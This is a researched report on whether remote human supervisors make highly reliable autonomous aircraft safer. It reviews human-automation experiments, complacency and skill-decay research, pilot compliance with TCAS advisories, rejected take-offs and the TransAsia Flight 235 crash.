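*Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* replicated the coloured-dot finding with a simulated security check. In Zhou's X-ray study, by contrast, people still improved slightly on the 90% reliable machine, but only when it gave simple "danger" or "safe" messages. When it used four messages to indicate different levels of confidence, their average d-prime fell to 1.87, compared with 2.56 for the machine alone. The study had only six people at each level of reliability, and Zhou excluded one participant who scored below the machine, reasoning that he must have misunderstood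 the task. Because scoring below the machine is the outcome in question, excluding him biases the results in people's favour.

None of these tasks involved events as rare as accidents. In the dot experiments, blue and orange were about equally common, and in Zhou's study 30% of the bags contained a forbidden item. The experiments are good evidence that people overrule accurate machines too often, but we can't use them to estimate how often an aircraft supervisor would.

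### The wider evidence on people and AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The tasks ranged from medical diagnosis to spotting fake reviews. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The paper reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two groups in standard deviations. A value of 0.2 is conventionally considered small and 0.5 medium.

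On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The combination did better than either alone when the person was better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One research team's experiments, which Vaccaro and colleagues describe, show both patterns with the same design and equally accurate AI:

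| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The people judging hotel reviews were barely better than chance, so they had little basis for choosing which of the AI's verdicts to reject. Someone supervising a highly reliable autonomous system is in the same position as them, not the people classifying birds, at least for decisions where the supervisor and the system have the same information.

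The average loss is less certain than the split between the experiments where pairs gained and those where they lost. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022–23. Comparing the pair with the better of two noisy scores also makes the pair look slightly worse than it is, though this wouldn't explain the split.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026, *AutoAnalysis*) have since repeated their analysis on an almost entirely new set of studies, all using generative AI, with AI agents finding the papers and extracting the results. People and AI together again did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). That estimate uses only 171 of the 1,955 results collected, because most came from experiments that never tested the AI by itself. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task,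 although those studies may have differed in other ways too.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, object that most of these experiments gave people no chance to learn. They re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 trials with no practice, and only ten papers had conditions that told participants whether they were right. In studies with such feedback, people and AI together tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12). In studies without it, they tended to do slightly worse (−0.17). The contrast was larger when the AI also explained its advice, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. The uncertainty ranges are wide, and no study had varied the feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies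 could explain the results.

The objection is a good one, but it probably doesn't show that a supervisor would improve the aircraft's decisions. Bartlett and McCarley's participants learned after every trial whether they had been right, had 50 practice trials with the aid, and still did worse than the aid. Supervisors of reliable aircraft also get very little feedback, because real failures hardly ever occur and nobody can see after an intervention what the autonomy would otherwise have done. Simulators could provide the missing feedback if the simulated failures resemble the ones that will happen.

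### When the person knows something the machine doesn't

A person can help a more accurate machine if they have information it lacks. *Human and Computer Task Allocation in Air Defense Systems* (Chinnis, Cohen and Bresnick, 1985) describes a study for the US Army in which 24 people identified simulated aircraft as friendly or hostile. The computer used four clues, such as whether the aircraft was in a safe-passage corridor, and each was right 60% of the time. A fifth clue, the side of the screen where the aircraft appeared, was right 76% of the time. The computer didn't use it, and the participants had to learn its value through practice.

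The main analysis covers cases in which the computer's four clues were split two against two, so that it could only guess. The best response was then to follow the fifth clue. The participants did so well above the 50% expected by chance, under all three ways of sharing the work:

| Who decides | Six aircraft on screen | Fifteen aircraft on screen |
|---|---|---|
| Person decides every case | 74.6% | 61.3% |
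| Computer decides clear cases and refers ties to the person | 72.2% | 70.9% |
| Computer decides every case and the person may reverse it | 71.7% | 64.5% |

A person who follows the clue 72% of the time identifies about 61% of these aircraft correctly, compared with 50% for the computer. With fifteen aircraft on screen, people kept nearly all of that advantage only if the computer flagged the cases where it needed help. When they had to find those cases themselves, they used the extra clue less.

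This is good evidence that people can learn and use information that a machine lacks, but weaker evidence that they can improve a very accurate machine. The analysis leaves out the cases in which the computer's decision was well supported and a person might have wrongly reversed it. The computer was also not very accurate. Its four clues would have identified about 65% of all the aircraft correctly, while the fifth clue alone would have identified 76%, so a participant who had learned the fifth clue could have been more accurate than the computer.

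Overriding a reliable machine requires much stronger evidence, but a supervisor's private information can still be enough if it is specific. A vague feeling that an approach looks wrong will probably arise on far too many safe flights to justify an intervention. The radio call about the stalled fuel truck is stronger evidence because hardly any safe landings follow such a call. How often remote supervisors have evidence that strong depends on what information reaches them on the ground and what the aircraft can detect for itself.

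## Do supervisors get worse as the automation gets better?

Good information doesn't help a supervisor who isn't looking at it or has forgotten how to respond. Both problems become more likely as failures get rarer, so r, the chance of a rescue, may fall as the autonomy improves.

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) gave the classic explanation of why supervisors might get worse, based mostly on industrial process plants and partly on flight decks. Designers automate whatever they can and leave a person to watch the automation and take over when it fails. The person then needs more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong, but reliable automation has left them with less practice than someone who controls the process all day.

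Bainbridge describes several ways this hurts. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-judged actions, while one who is out of practice makes it swing back and forth and can't tell whether the fault or their own clumsiness is causing the swings. People also recall knowledge more easily if they use it often. In plants run by hand, operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over has had no such preparation.

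Bainbridge cites vigilance research showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on something that hardly ever changes. An automatic alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

A supervisor of very reliable aircraft would almost never see one heading for an accident. Suppose a supervisor watches 20 flights a day for 220 days a year. If the aircraft would have 10 accidents per million flights without human intervention, the supervisor would see a flight heading for an accident about once every 23 years. At one accident per million flights, that would happen about once every 227 years.

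### What happens to attention

Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its risks warrant because it has been reliable. Raja Parasuraman and colleagues ran the best-known experiments on it. In *Is Something Wrong?*, Gawron (2019) summarises one in which people did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while also watching for engine malfunctions. Those who checked the engines themselves detected 70% of malfunctions, while those who monitored an automated system that did the checking detected less than 40%. Pilots did better, but still detected less than 60%. In another experiment, people noticed fewer of the automation's failures when it was more reliable.

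In the original 1993 study, Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh compared automation whose reliability stayed constant with automation that alternated between high and low reliability every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people were much worse at noticing failures when reliability was constant. When monitoring was their only task, however, they noticed failures well in both cases. This suggests that complacency is partly a way of rationing attention, since busy people look less at automation that has been working reliably. It should therefore be a bigger problem for someone supervising twelve drones than for someone supervising one Caravan.

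Supervisors most easily overlook the failures they are most needed to catch. Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, had 96 people monitor several automated displays that were 70%, 85% or 95% reliable. Participants overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, and did worse when they had more to do. A false alarm draws attention, but nothing on the screen changes when the automation fails to detect a truck on the runway.

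Supervisors who do check the automation may not check it properly. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, review experiments in which people supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid offered a diagnosis, which participants could check against the system's readings. In one study 21% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis, and in another 75% did. Most of them had not checked it fully, and people who had never seen the aid fail were more likely to accept it unchecked. Manzey and colleagues also describe people who looked at the contradictory readings without taking them in.

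These experiments probably understate the problem in one respect. A system that is 95% reliable fails far more often than an aircraft can be allowed to, and Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2023) note in *Near-Perfect Automation* that researchers have rarely studied near-perfect systems. Most experiments also include several failures per session, and people often miss the first but get better at noticing later ones. A supervisor may face only one real automation failure in their career, so they may never get that practice.

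Monitoring isn't always worse than doing the job by hand, though. Gawron describes a 1977 study in which 15 professional pilots landed a simulated aircraft in zero visibility. The autopilot handled part of the flying, and the pilots overlooked failures only in the part they did by hand. Later experiments with a simpler tracking task found the opposite. This may be because controlling a system lets people feel how it responds, which helps them notice faults only if they have enough attention left for those cues, and pilots landing blind may not have had enough. A supervisor on the ground can't feel the aircraft respond, but does have attention to spare, at least with only a few aircraft to watch.

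### Does it get worse as the automation does more?

Researchers have also varied how much of a task the automation does, which they call the degree of automation. At a low degree it might only highlight a problem, while at a high degree it chooses a response and carries it out. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies, which found that more automation went with better performance when the automation worked and worse performance when it failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

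The meta-analysis used a rank correlation, which is +1 if performance always improves with more automation and −1 if it always gets worse. The average was +0.51 for routine work and −0.34 for taking over after the automation broke down. The correlation for taking over was −0.90 among studies comparing automation that only analyses a situation with automation that also chooses what to do.

These figures measure how consistently performance got worse, not by how much. Only nine of the 18 studies measured how people coped after a breakdown, and the −0.90 comes from two of them, both from the same research group. Most participants in the 18 studies were students. Autonomous aircraft already choose and carry out their own actions, so the result may help explain why r starts low. It doesn't show that r falls further when the same software becomes more reliable.

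Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubt that the effect matters in real workplaces. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they question whether the existing data can guide the design of complex systems. They then ran their own test in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed nuclear operators followed realistic procedures in a full power plant simulator, with different degrees of automation. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling failures, and their situation awareness (their grasp of what was going on) even improved.

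Wickens and colleagues object that the failure in the study was in the plant rather than in the automation. A valve failed to close, while the automation that helped crews carry out procedures kept working throughout. Better automation might well help people deal with a broken valve. The study also had only eight crews, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The study's researchers measured situation awareness by asking operators which readings were important, not what those readings currently were. The operators reported feeling more cut off from the process when the automation did more.

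The objection about the valve is weaker than it looks, because automation often goes wrong when something beneath it breaks. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, flight-control software pushed the nose down because a sensor gave false readings. But a supervisor can rescue an aircraft only if the autonomy is failing to cope, and the nuclear study didn't test that. The study also has two serious flaws: its sample was small, and every scenario involved a valve stuck open, so crews probably expected trouble after the first one. The study is a good reason not to apply percentages from student experiments to trained professionals, but it is much weaker evidence that professionals are immune, especially since Parasuraman's pilots also missed many failures.

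### What happens to skills

A supervisor may notice a failure at once and still not remember how to deal with it. This is skill decay, the loss of ability through lack of practice. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, notes that the armed forces have the same problem with tasks that soldiers must be ready for but may never perform for real.

Airline pilots are a useful comparison because autopilots do much of their flying. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly routine and non-routine flights in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the pilots remained good at scanning instruments and controlling the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. Their thinking skills held up less well, and with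 the navigation systems switched off, they struggled to keep track of the situation and diagnose problems quickly.

Stephen Casner told Inside Science that hand-eye skills, like riding a bike, tend to last once learned well, whereas cognitive skills require people to stop and think about the situation and their past experience. Inattention may also play a part. AIN's *Prolonged use automation dulls pilots edge* (2014) links the pilots' difficulties to relying heavily on the computers while letting their minds wander.

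Other studies are less reassuring about hand-flying. Gillen (2010) asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation. The pilots believed they were still highly skilled, but their performance on all five was below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate. *Flying the Needles* (2016), which tested 126 airline pilots on a manual approach, concludes that automation erodes fine-motor flying skills. These results may be compatible with Casner's, because pilots could keep the basic skill but lose precision. Bainbridge argued that fine timing and the size of each correction deteriorate first.

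More recent evidence about pilots is mostly opinion. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* reports survey results, presented in 2025, that manual skills are declining even among experienced instructors. *ICAO Study*, by Massy-Beresford and Broderick, reports that a working group of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, also found many pilots too reliant on automation and weak at hand-flying. Since the pilots Gillen tested misjudged their own skills, surveys are a poor way to measure how much skill pilots have lost.

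Hand-flying matters less for a supervisor on the ground. Supervising a modern autonomous aircraft mostly means working out what is wrong and choosing a diversion or a landing site, and these are the kinds of skills that faded in Casner's pilots. The first supervisors may be former pilots who have made such decisions for years. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on skills their operators had learned by running the plants manually, and that later generations would never acquire those skills.

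### What this does to the break-even point

Gawron describes a model that divides the response to a failure into detecting it, identifying it and correcting it. The probability of a rescue, r, is the product of the chances of succeeding at each step, so modest losses at each step compound. If a supervisor has an 80% chance of succeeding at each step, r is about 0.5. If boredom lowers the chance of detection to 40% and lack of practice lowers the other two chances to 50% each, r is 0.1.

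The same fall in r raised the invented fleet's break-even point from 2 to 10 accidents per million flights. If r fell because supervisors had never seen a failure, better autonomy would itself cause supervision to stop adding safety sooner.

How far the break-even point really moves also depends on h, which boredom and lack of practice can change too:

| Supervisor | r | Accidents caused per million flights | Break-even point, per million flights |
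|---|---|---|---|
| Alert and in practice | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Rescues a fifth as many flights, but intervenes needlessly as often as before | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Also makes a fifth as many needless interventions | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| The same, but each needless intervention is twice as dangerous | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 |

Relying on alarms would push supervisors towards the second row. Even a bored supervisor notices an alarm, so false alarms would still cause needless interventions. The autonomy would probably already handle most of the problems it could detect well enough to raise an alarm, and the supervisor would miss many of the problems that raised none.

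There is some evidence that people become less likely to report a drop in reliability as automation improves. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, analysed an experiment in which 60 people checked smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. The aid started out 75% or 90% reliable and sometimes got worse without warning. Participants had to press a button if they thought its reliability had dropped. After 100 trials, a typical participant had an even chance of reporting a drop of about 2.5 percentage points if the aid had started at 75%, but the drop had to be about 4.6 points if it had started at 90%.

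In the same model, people working with the more reliable aid were less likely to report a real decline in its reliability, which looks like complacency, but their false reports fell even more. If nothing had changed, a typical participant had about a 31% chance of wrongly reporting a decline in the 75% reliable aid, compared with 9% for the 90% reliable one. After a real decline of five percentage points, the chances of reporting it were about 68% and 55%. So people working with the better aid raised far fewer false alarms for each real decline they caught. One reason is that a rise in errors from 10% to 15% is easier to notice than a rise from 25% to 30%.

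An inspection task with frequent errors isn't much like supervising aircraft, and participants knew they were looking for a decline. Still, if aircraft supervisors became more cautious in the same way, h could fall at least as fast as r, in which case the break-even point would not rise.

### Can practice and test failures keep supervisors ready?

Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift. That might suit a slow industrial process, but it could be dangerous with aircraft. A supervisor who took over one of 20 daily flights for practice would make 50,000 practice interventions per million flights. If each were as dangerous as an unneeded intervention in the invented fleet, the practice would cause 50 accidents. Even if planned practice were 100 times safer, it would cause half an accident per million flights, half as many as the supervisor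 already causes.

Simulators avoid that risk. According to Bainbridge, a simple simulator is enough for learning how a process generally behaves, but learning to react quickly and accurately takes a realistic one. She thinks the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people rarely have to step in.

It is less clear how much of r such training would restore. *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills in an Automated Cockpit Environment* sets out a programme of simulator and line training for pilots, with mathematical models of skill decay, but it doesn't test whether pilots who follow it keep their skills. The life-support experiments give some direct evidence for showing people failures in training, because participants who had seen the aid fail were less likely to accept its diagnoses unchecked. They don't show whether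 the habit of checking would last through years of uneventful flights.

Instructors can only simulate failures they have thought of, and engineers will probably have fixed many of those in the software. So rehearsing specific failures best prepares supervisors for those the autonomy is least likely to leave to them. Bainbridge recommends teaching general strategies instead, such as how to work out an unfamiliar problem from the information available. Practice in choosing landing sites or recognising false sensor readings could help with many failures that nobody has predicted.

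Simulated failures could help supervisors stay attentive. An operator might occasionally show a supervisor a fake problem during a real shift, such as a drone whose battery appears to drain too fast, and block any command from reaching the aircraft. Bainbridge warns against making the automation itself fail more often, because people would stop trusting it. A fake problem on the screen would be safer, especially if the software revealed the test straight afterwards, though it could still distract the supervisor from a real one.

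Tests would also change what supervisors expect. With one test a month, the supervisor who watches 4,400 flights a year would see a failure on about one flight in 370. If the autonomy alone would have 10 accidents per million flights, there would be about 270 tests for every real failure. Some supervisors might start treating every problem as a test and respond too casually. Others might expect failures and intervene more readily on safe flights.

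Test failures therefore raise safety only if the extra rescues outnumber the extra accidents. Suppose monthly tests raised r from 0.1 back to 0.5 but also made unneeded interventions five times as common. The break-even point would stay at 10 in a million, and below that accident rate the tests would make the fleet less safe. If unneeded interventions stayed as rare as before, the break-even point would return to 2 in a million. Operators would therefore have to track how supervisors behave on ordinary flights as well as how many tests they pass.

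## How often do pilots make an emergency worse?

How much harm a supervisor does depends partly on how often trained people take the wrong action in a rare emergency. The most useful evidence comes from how airline pilots have handled near-collisions, abandoned take-offs and engine failures. They quite often respond too weakly or too late, and much less often do something actively harmful. The record of engine failures also gives some reason to doubt that harmful actions become rarer as the machines improve.

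### What a collision advisory asks pilots to do

Airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system, or TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft by their transponder signals. If one comes too close, TCAS first warns the pilots so they can look for it. If the danger persists, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or adjust vertical speed. When both aircraft receive advisories, the two systems coordinate so that, for example, one climbs while the other descends.

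IATA, the airlines' trade association, and EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, set out the correct response to a collision avoidance advisory in *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022). Pilots should start the advised manoeuvre within five seconds, even if a controller has told them to do something else. They may disregard the advisory only if following it would endanger the aircraft, for instance when a ground-proximity warning is sounding. On most aircraft, the pilot has to disconnect the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre by hand.

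Pilots get little real practice responding to advisories. *What's going on up there?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020) found one advisory per 6,567 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would see one about every eight years.

Many advisories also concern aircraft that would have missed each other anyway. For example, an airliner may be climbing fast towards 30,000 feet while another cruises at 31,000. TCAS projects the climb forward and doesn't account for the first aircraft's plan to stop at 30,000 feet, so it may issue a "level off" advisory. About two-thirds of the advisories that Drozdowski and Michalski counted were of this type.

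### How often do pilots follow advisories?

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), the latest version of the same study, analysed a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. It examined 1,176 advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, long enough for a pilot to respond, and could assess the response to about 1,030 of them.

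The strict method compares the aircraft's vertical speed with the speed the advisory required. A second method allows for the pilot's reaction time and for how quickly an aircraft can change its vertical speed.

| Method | Followed | Too weak or no response | Opposite direction | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, after 8 seconds | 38% | 24% | 34% | 5% |
| Strict, after 12 seconds | 55% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
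| Allowing for reaction time, after 8 seconds | 55% | 40% | 1% | 4% |

The two methods disagree most about which responses count as opposite, the most dangerous error. For example, an aircraft may be climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when its pilots get an advisory to level off. If they take the permitted five seconds to react and then respond at the standard rate, the aircraft will still be climbing at about 650 feet per minute after eight seconds. The strict method can therefore classify a correct response as opposite. The second method classifies a response as opposite only if the pilots have changed the vertical speed in the wrong direction.

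Press and industry accounts of the study differ partly because of this. FlightGlobal reported that pilots flew 33% of advisories in the opposite direction, which was the strict figure in the first edition. *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts*, in Airbus's Safety First, reports that crews reacted correctly to 58.7% of advisories, and that opposite reactions, excessive reactions and no reaction made up a combined 11.5%. Those numbers are close to the study's results for airline pilots alone under the second method.

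The better estimate of how often a pilot makes things worse is probably 1%. Michalski and Drozdowski think the strict method may count too many opposite responses, though they would want data recorded on the aircraft to confirm this.

Pilots did worst when an advisory required more than levelling off. By the second method, they followed about a third of advisories to climb or descend. When the aircraft had been flying level, they made no detectable response to 24 of 38 of these advisories. They changed vertical speed in the wrong direction after nine of the 270 climb and descend advisories, or about 3%. TCAS sometimes strengthens or reverses an advisory because the first manoeuvre isn't working. Pilots responded incorrectly to more than half of those changes, although there were few.

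Pilots' own accounts look much better. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017) reports a survey in which 3,800 pilots answered questions about the previous five years. Of the 1,321 who had received a resolution advisory (RA) and answered the follow-up questions, 194, or about 15%, remembered at least one that they could not follow or had not followed precisely. EUROCONTROL's flyer of the same name gives this as "15% of RAs not followed", but it is the share of pilots, not of advisories. The full study estimates that pilots didn't follow about 11% of advisories.

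Pilot surveys can miss errors that radar records. If a pilot climbs at 1,000 feet per minute when the advisory required 1,500, radar data will show the difference, but the pilot may remember having followed the instruction. People who volunteer for a survey may also leave out their mistakes.

The two sources' figures are much closer for the most dangerous error, flying in the opposite direction to the advisory. Pilots in the survey said they had done this in about 6% of the cases where they didn't follow the advisory. Those cases were about 11% of all advisories, so the error occurred in roughly 0.6% of the total, compared with 1% in the radar study.

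### Were the pilots wrong to ignore the advisories?

Pilots often had a reason for not following an advisory. Of those who gave an explanation in the survey, 45% said they had seen the other aircraft or were avoiding it by eye, 15% said the advisory had ended before they could respond, and 11% said they were too close to the ground. EUROCONTROL considers that about 38% of the explanations might be legitimate, not counting those from pilots who had the other aircraft in sight.

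Few of the encounters would have ended in a collision, whatever the pilots did. Michalski and Drozdowski found only 87 in which the two aircraft passed within one nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically, after excluding excessive responses and aircraft that received more than one advisory. For one type of level-off advisory, the average vertical gap was larger after "opposite" responses (872 feet) than after correct ones (615 feet), probably because many of those pilots were just slow to level off and the aircraft would not have collided anyway.

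The defence is weaker for instructions to climb or descend. Among the close encounters, vertical gaps after these advisories averaged about 450 feet when pilots followed them, 310 when they responded too weakly and 230 when the aircraft was still moving the wrong way. Only five pilots had followed the advisory, so the exact averages mean little, but their order is what one would expect.

Pilots' ability to see the other aircraft also explains only some of their failures to follow advisories. Pilots see each other most easily at low altitude, where aircraft fly more slowly, and nearly half of the unfollowed advisories in the survey came below 3,000 feet. But the radar study found poor compliance at high altitude too.

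A pilot who can see another aircraft can still misjudge what it is doing. EUROCONTROL describes a business jet approaching an airport as a small Cessna flew towards it. The jet's crew saw the Cessna and ignored an advisory to climb, not realising that the Cessna was also descending. The two aircraft passed at the same height, 0.2 nautical miles apart. Following the advisory would have separated them vertically by more than 250 feet.

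Controllers can also cause the error. *TCAS RA Survey* summarises a 2011 incident over Switzerland in which a business jet's crew received a TCAS advisory to climb but followed a controller's clearance to descend. The jet passed an airliner, separated by 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, a Russian airliner's crew also followed a controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS advisory to climb. They hit a cargo jet whose crew was following an advisory to descend, and all 71 people on the two aircraft died.

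These cases are rare, but they are over-represented among the worst near-misses. EUROCONTROL reviewed 90 serious losses of separation between aircraft en route. In two of the seven most severe, crews had failed to follow an advisory and only luck prevented a collision.

### What changes when the autopilot flies the advisory?

Airbus has connected TCAS to the autopilot on some of its aircraft. When an advisory comes, the autopilot flies the required vertical speed plus a small margin. The pilots can let it fly the manoeuvre, or disconnect it and fly by hand with guidance on their displays. All A350s and A380s have the function, but Airbus found that it was active on only slightly more than 30% of the A320-family and A330 aircraft it analysed.

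SESAR's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA*, a 2011 study from the European air traffic research programme, simulated giving every aircraft with TCAS an autopilot that follows its advisories automatically. For manual responses, it assumed that about 20% of pilots don't respond to advisories and that the rest respond perfectly. Under that assumption, the collision risk with TCAS was 32.3% of the risk without it. This fell to 12.5% if the autopilot followed every advisory within four seconds.

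If the same 20% of pilots still prevented their aircraft from following advisories, the remaining risk was 30.9%, hardly better than without automation. Nearly all of the benefit came from making sure that either the pilot or the autopilot responded. If the autopilot took seven seconds to respond, and the same pilots still blocked it, the remaining risk rose to 38.6%, which was worse than leaving the manoeuvre to pilots who responded on time.

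The simulation probably overstates the benefit somewhat, because a real pilot who ignores an advisory may be avoiding the other aircraft by eye. It is still good evidence that letting a person refuse a manoeuvre can cancel most of the gain from automating it.

Airbus analysed more than 130,000 A350 and A380 flights and found that crews kept the autopilot on for 91% of advisories. If those flights averaged eight hours and advisories were as common as in Europe, there would have been about 160 advisories, and crews would have disconnected the autopilot in about 14. Some of those crews may then have flown the manoeuvre correctly by hand, so the 9% takeover rate is not an error rate.

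People may trust the autopilot less when an advisory looks wrong. Researchers at Georgia Tech tested pilots in a simulator (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013, *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*). On average, pilots complied for 96.6% of an advisory's duration, but they complied throughout in only 68% of runs. Training helped, while changing the traffic display made no significant difference. Automating the response increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced compliance with the "crossing climb", an advisory in which the aircraft must climb through the other aircraft's altitude.

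A likely reason is that a crossing manoeuvre looks like flying towards the danger. EUROCONTROL describes a Boeing 777 captain who ignored a "crossing descend" advisory, judging from the traffic display that descending would bring the aircraft closer to a business jet. The captain levelled off instead, and the two aircraft passed 100 to 200 feet apart vertically and half a nautical mile apart horizontally. A supervisor watching a map of traffic could easily make the same mistake.

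Airbus has also reduced the number of needless advisories. As its newer aircraft approach their assigned altitude, the autopilot slows the climb or descent if traffic is near, so TCAS is less likely to issue a "level off" advisory. Crews therefore have fewer opportunities to respond badly.

### How often do pilots abandon a take-off they should have continued?

Inagaki's analysis of who should decide to abandon a take-off depended on the decision speed, which pilots call V1. Crews calculate it before each take-off from the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather. Above V1, they should normally continue, because the aircraft can take off even if one engine has failed but may not have enough runway left to stop.

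The *Takeoff Safety Training Aid*, which the FAA and the aviation industry produced in the early 1990s, reviewed 74 cases up to 1990 in which a Western-built jet ran off the end of the runway after its crew rejected a take-off. More than half of the crews had started to stop after V1. Only about a quarter of the cases involved any loss of engine thrust, and many of the others began with a burst tyre or a warning light. The review concluded that about 55% of the 74 aircraft would probably have landed safely if their crews had continued the take-off.

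That 55% is a share of overruns, not of rejected take-offs. Crews rejected about one take-off in 3,000, and about one in 1,000 of those rejections led to an overrun. Most rejections are harmless because they happen early, with about three-quarters beginning at 80 knots or less, when stopping is easy. Only about 2% begin above 120 knots. If all the overruns had come from that 2%, about one in 20 of those rejections would have ended off the runway.

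The "one in 1,000" figure for the invented fleet is therefore a reasonable average for rejected take-offs, but a poor guide to dangerous moments.

In the pilots' defence, they had a second or two to decide whether a bang was a burst tyre or something that would stop the aircraft from flying, while the reviewers had months to assess that decision. Counting overruns also leaves out the take-offs that crews rightly abandoned. The review is good evidence that wrong rejections cause accidents, but not that pilots should lose the power to reject a take-off.

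### Did mistakes become rarer as engines improved?

In 1998, the American and European aerospace industry associations published a study of accidents in which the crew responded inappropriately to an engine malfunction. The aircraft could have survived these malfunctions if the crew had handled them properly. Typical errors were rejecting a take-off above V1 after a loud engine surge, losing control of an aircraft with thrust on only one side, and shutting down the wrong engine.

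The study found that the rate of these accidents per departure had stayed about the same for many years, even though engines had become much more reliable. It concluded that crews were probably responding wrongly to a larger share of the malfunctions that still occurred. For example, if malfunctions had become five times rarer, a constant accident rate would mean each one was five times as likely to end in this kind of accident.

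Pilots who rarely meet an engine failure get less practice at recognising one, and the study also criticised simulators for not reproducing the noise and vibration of real malfunctions. Alternatively, better engineering may have removed the malfunctions that were easiest to recognise, leaving more confusing ones. With only a few such accidents each year, a moderate decline would also have been hard to detect. The study is nearly 30 years old, and manufacturers and regulators have since produced new training material, so the accident rate may have fallen.

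The finding still matters for the break-even point, because a supervisor adds to h by causing an accident after an engine malfunction that the autonomy could have handled. If the number of such accidents per flight stays constant as the machines improve, h stays constant while q falls, as the simple formula assumes.

TransAsia Airways Flight 235 shows how this can happen. On 4 February 2015, the twin-propeller ATR 72 took off from Taipei with 58 people on board. At about 1,200 feet, a faulty signal caused an automatic system to feather the right propeller, turning its blades edge-on to the airflow so that they produced almost no drag or thrust. The system also increased the left engine's power. An ATR 72 can climb on one engine, so the aircraft could still fly.

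The captain disconnected the autopilot and reduced power on the left engine, the one still working. The other pilot asked to cross-check, but the crew never properly completed the procedure to identify the failed engine, and the captain then shut the left engine down. The aircraft lost speed and stalled. The captain realised the mistake only seconds before the crash, too late to restart the engine. Less than two minutes after the first warning, the aircraft clipped a road bridge and crashed into the Keelung River, killing 43 people.

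Taiwan's Aviation Safety Council also found that the crew had missed an earlier chance to avoid the accident. They should have rejected the take-off when the automatic propeller system did not show as armed during the run. They continued, and later took the wrong action while the aircraft could still fly.

The automation was also at fault, because it feathered the propeller of an engine that hadn't failed. But the aircraft could still have survived if the captain's response hadn't made the situation worse.

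### How much of this applies to a remote supervisor?

Most of these pilots had to act. If an airline pilot ignores a collision advisory on an aircraft without the Airbus function, nobody carries out the manoeuvre. A supervisor may do nothing, because the autonomy should respond by itself. This changes which errors matter:

| Pilot's error | Result if a remote supervisor did the same |
|---|---|
| Responds weakly or not at all to a collision advisory | No harm, if the autonomy flies the manoeuvre |
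| Flies against a collision advisory | Possible collision, if the supervisor's command takes priority |
| Rejects a take-off above the decision speed | Possible overrun, with the data link adding a delay |
| Shuts down the wrong engine | Possible crash, if the supervisor can control the engines |

For collision avoidance, the 1% of responses in the wrong direction is a better guide to the harm supervisors might do than the headline figure of 38%. Most of the poor responses in the radar study are in the first row, so the 38% is not a sign that supervisors would mishandle most emergencies.

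We can roughly estimate h from these records for a supervisor with an airline pilot's powers and error rates. One short-haul airline in the EUROCONTROL study received an advisory about once every 3,300 flights. If pilots fly 1% of advisories the wrong way, they make about three such errors per million flights. If one in 100 of those errors causes a collision, which is a guess and probably a high one, that adds 0.03 accidents per million flights.

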